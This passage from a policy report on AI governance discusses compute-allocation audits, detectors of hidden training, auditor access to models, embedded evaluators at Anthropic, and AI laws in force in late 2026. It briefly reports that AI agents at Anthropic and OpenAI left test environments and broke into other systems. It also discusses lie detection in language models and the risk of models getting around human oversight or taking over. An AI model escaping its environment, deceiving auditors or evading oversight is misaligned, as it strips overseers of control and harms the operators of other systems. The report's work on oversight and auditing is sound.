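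The result is promising, but it comes from 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separate sensors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need a second way to check each one. The method also relies on the operator to make the reference recordings honestly. If the operator trains a model while making them, the detector can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. The method can tell training from inference, but it can't tell capability research from safety research, which is the hardest part of the classification.

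### The separate proposal to slow research

Dean and Larsen also propose that developers move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

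People can support the disclosures without supporting the cap. Investors, customers and safety researchers have reasons to want to know how a developer uses its compute, even if they want the developer to go faster. A cap, however, is hard to enforce without reliable figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a required delay before staff can use a new model. Lifland, who works with Dean and Larsen, has medium confidence in the overall case.

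A cap would also require better auditing than a report published only for information. Without a cap, a company that wrongly reports 64 percent instead of 70 gains little. Under a 15 percent cap, an undetected error of 6 percentage points would let a company do 40 percent more capability research than the rules allow.

### What access buys an auditor

Auditors usually ask for deeper access to a company's models, and companies usually resist. Goyal and colleagues tested how much this access helps compared with letting the auditor make more queries or use a larger analysis program. They trained many analysis programs with different combinations of access, query count and program size, and measured how well each did on three tasks.

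In one task, the program estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger program improved the estimates most. Deeper access to the model made little difference, which makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the model's answers.

Another task was to catch a developer who passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. A program with access to only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it could make. Access to the calculations inside the model helped considerably.

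The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the programs by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. Programs given 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.92 for programs given just 100 conversations and access to one internal layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, the average rose to 0.98, and access to more layers added very little.

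The programs did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and in some cases more access lowered the score. An auditor who has learned to spot one kind of deception may therefore be overconfident about spotting other kinds.

Auditors and companies can use these results to bargain. A company that refuses to reveal a model's inner workings could offer many more queries instead, which would be a good trade for some tests but a poor one when the auditor suspects the company of faking the answers. An audit of compute records is closer to the second case, since the auditor needs to know whether the records are genuine. However, Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to logs or documents, and two of their tasks used very small models with only five inputs. The study supports matching access to the task, but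 it doesn't establish how much access a frontier developer should grant.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Evaluators with this access can follow a model through training, talk to staff and see how managers make decisions. That could bring them closer to level 3 than testers who only get a few weeks to query a finished model.

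Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic said many details were unsettled, including what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report and who should fund them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR started first-hand work in October. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI has hosted outside assessors since November.

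METR's terms with Anthropic have improved, but Anthropic still has a good deal of control over what the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic made no redactions. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that material was redacted and whether any finding depended on it.

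Anthropic had the right to remove material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to trust its judgment where they can't check the removed evidence.

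METR has been willing to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, although it was awkward for the company.

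Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic.

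The published disagreement is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company to be critical. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The six evaluators stay at the company's invitation, and they can report problems but can't make anyone fix them.

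### Secrets, security, cost and payment

Developers' main objection to audits is that compute figures are trade secrets. Anthropic counts compute and training information among the things it can't publish. The concern is reasonable, because a sudden jump in the capability share could reveal a large training run. Publishing percentages without totals, or delaying publication by a few months, would reduce the problem. The auditor could still see the current figures.

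Cryptography may eventually let a company prove some claims without revealing its secrets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a developer to commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given response. An auditor could use the method to confirm that customers get the model that passed the tests, but not to find out whether the company has other, untested models.

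Outside auditors create the same security risks as internal ones, and Brundage and colleagues suggest similar precautions, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Specialised software can let auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which makes such software, has tried the software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

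Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million buys about 13 minutes of its compute. The time audits take from senior engineers is a more serious burden, and both the cost and the lost time would be much harder on a small developer. If only careful companies pay for audits, their less careful competitors gain a slight advantage, which is an argument for requiring audits of everyone.

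The most persuasive objection to outside audits is that the company under audit often pays the auditor. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a commercial relationship to protect. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet.

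Working without payment makes an evaluator more independent, but a company can still influence it through access and editing rights almost as easily as it could through fees. METR received no payment for assessing Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to regulate them. Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people who moved between developers and audit firms would have to wait before working on related audits. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

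### What the law requires

By early December 2026, some legal duties were in force and others were about to begin.

| Law | Status | Main duties that depend on internal records |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, assess risks from internal use, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Document each model's training and tests, and supply the documents on request |
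| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| US, FRONTIER Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Would require audits |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Any further training by the developer counts toward this total. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their published frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

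SB 53 doesn't require a project register or a run log, but these duties are hard to meet without something similar. Its one explicit record-keeping rule requires a developer that redacts a document before publishing it to keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to someone in charge. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers an unregistered model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

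Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident under SB 53, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. An internal log should therefore include many events that the company has no legal duty to report.

Dean and Larsen suggest that developers start by including compute disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks. The law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow those frameworks, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about the cost of 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute. This helps explain why Dean and Larsen want to move the figures into financial reports or another channel with greater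 liability as soon as possible.

The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documents that include the computing resources and time used for training, and to give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. A company that can't reconstruct the FLOP total for an old training run could therefore have trouble complying, even if the model is harmless. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

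According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents left test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the Commission goes ahead, the companies' records of who approved each test and which networks the agents could contact are likely to be important evidence.

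New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which leaves much less time than California's deadline to work out which model was involved and who was running it. Illinois's SB 315 will go further by requiring outside audits every year, and Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Developers have until 2028 to prepare, but auditors that year may want records from 2027.

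A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also make audits of frontier developers mandatory. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Anthropic drafted its own variation, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that the draft was clearly better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A federal law that overrides state law could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.
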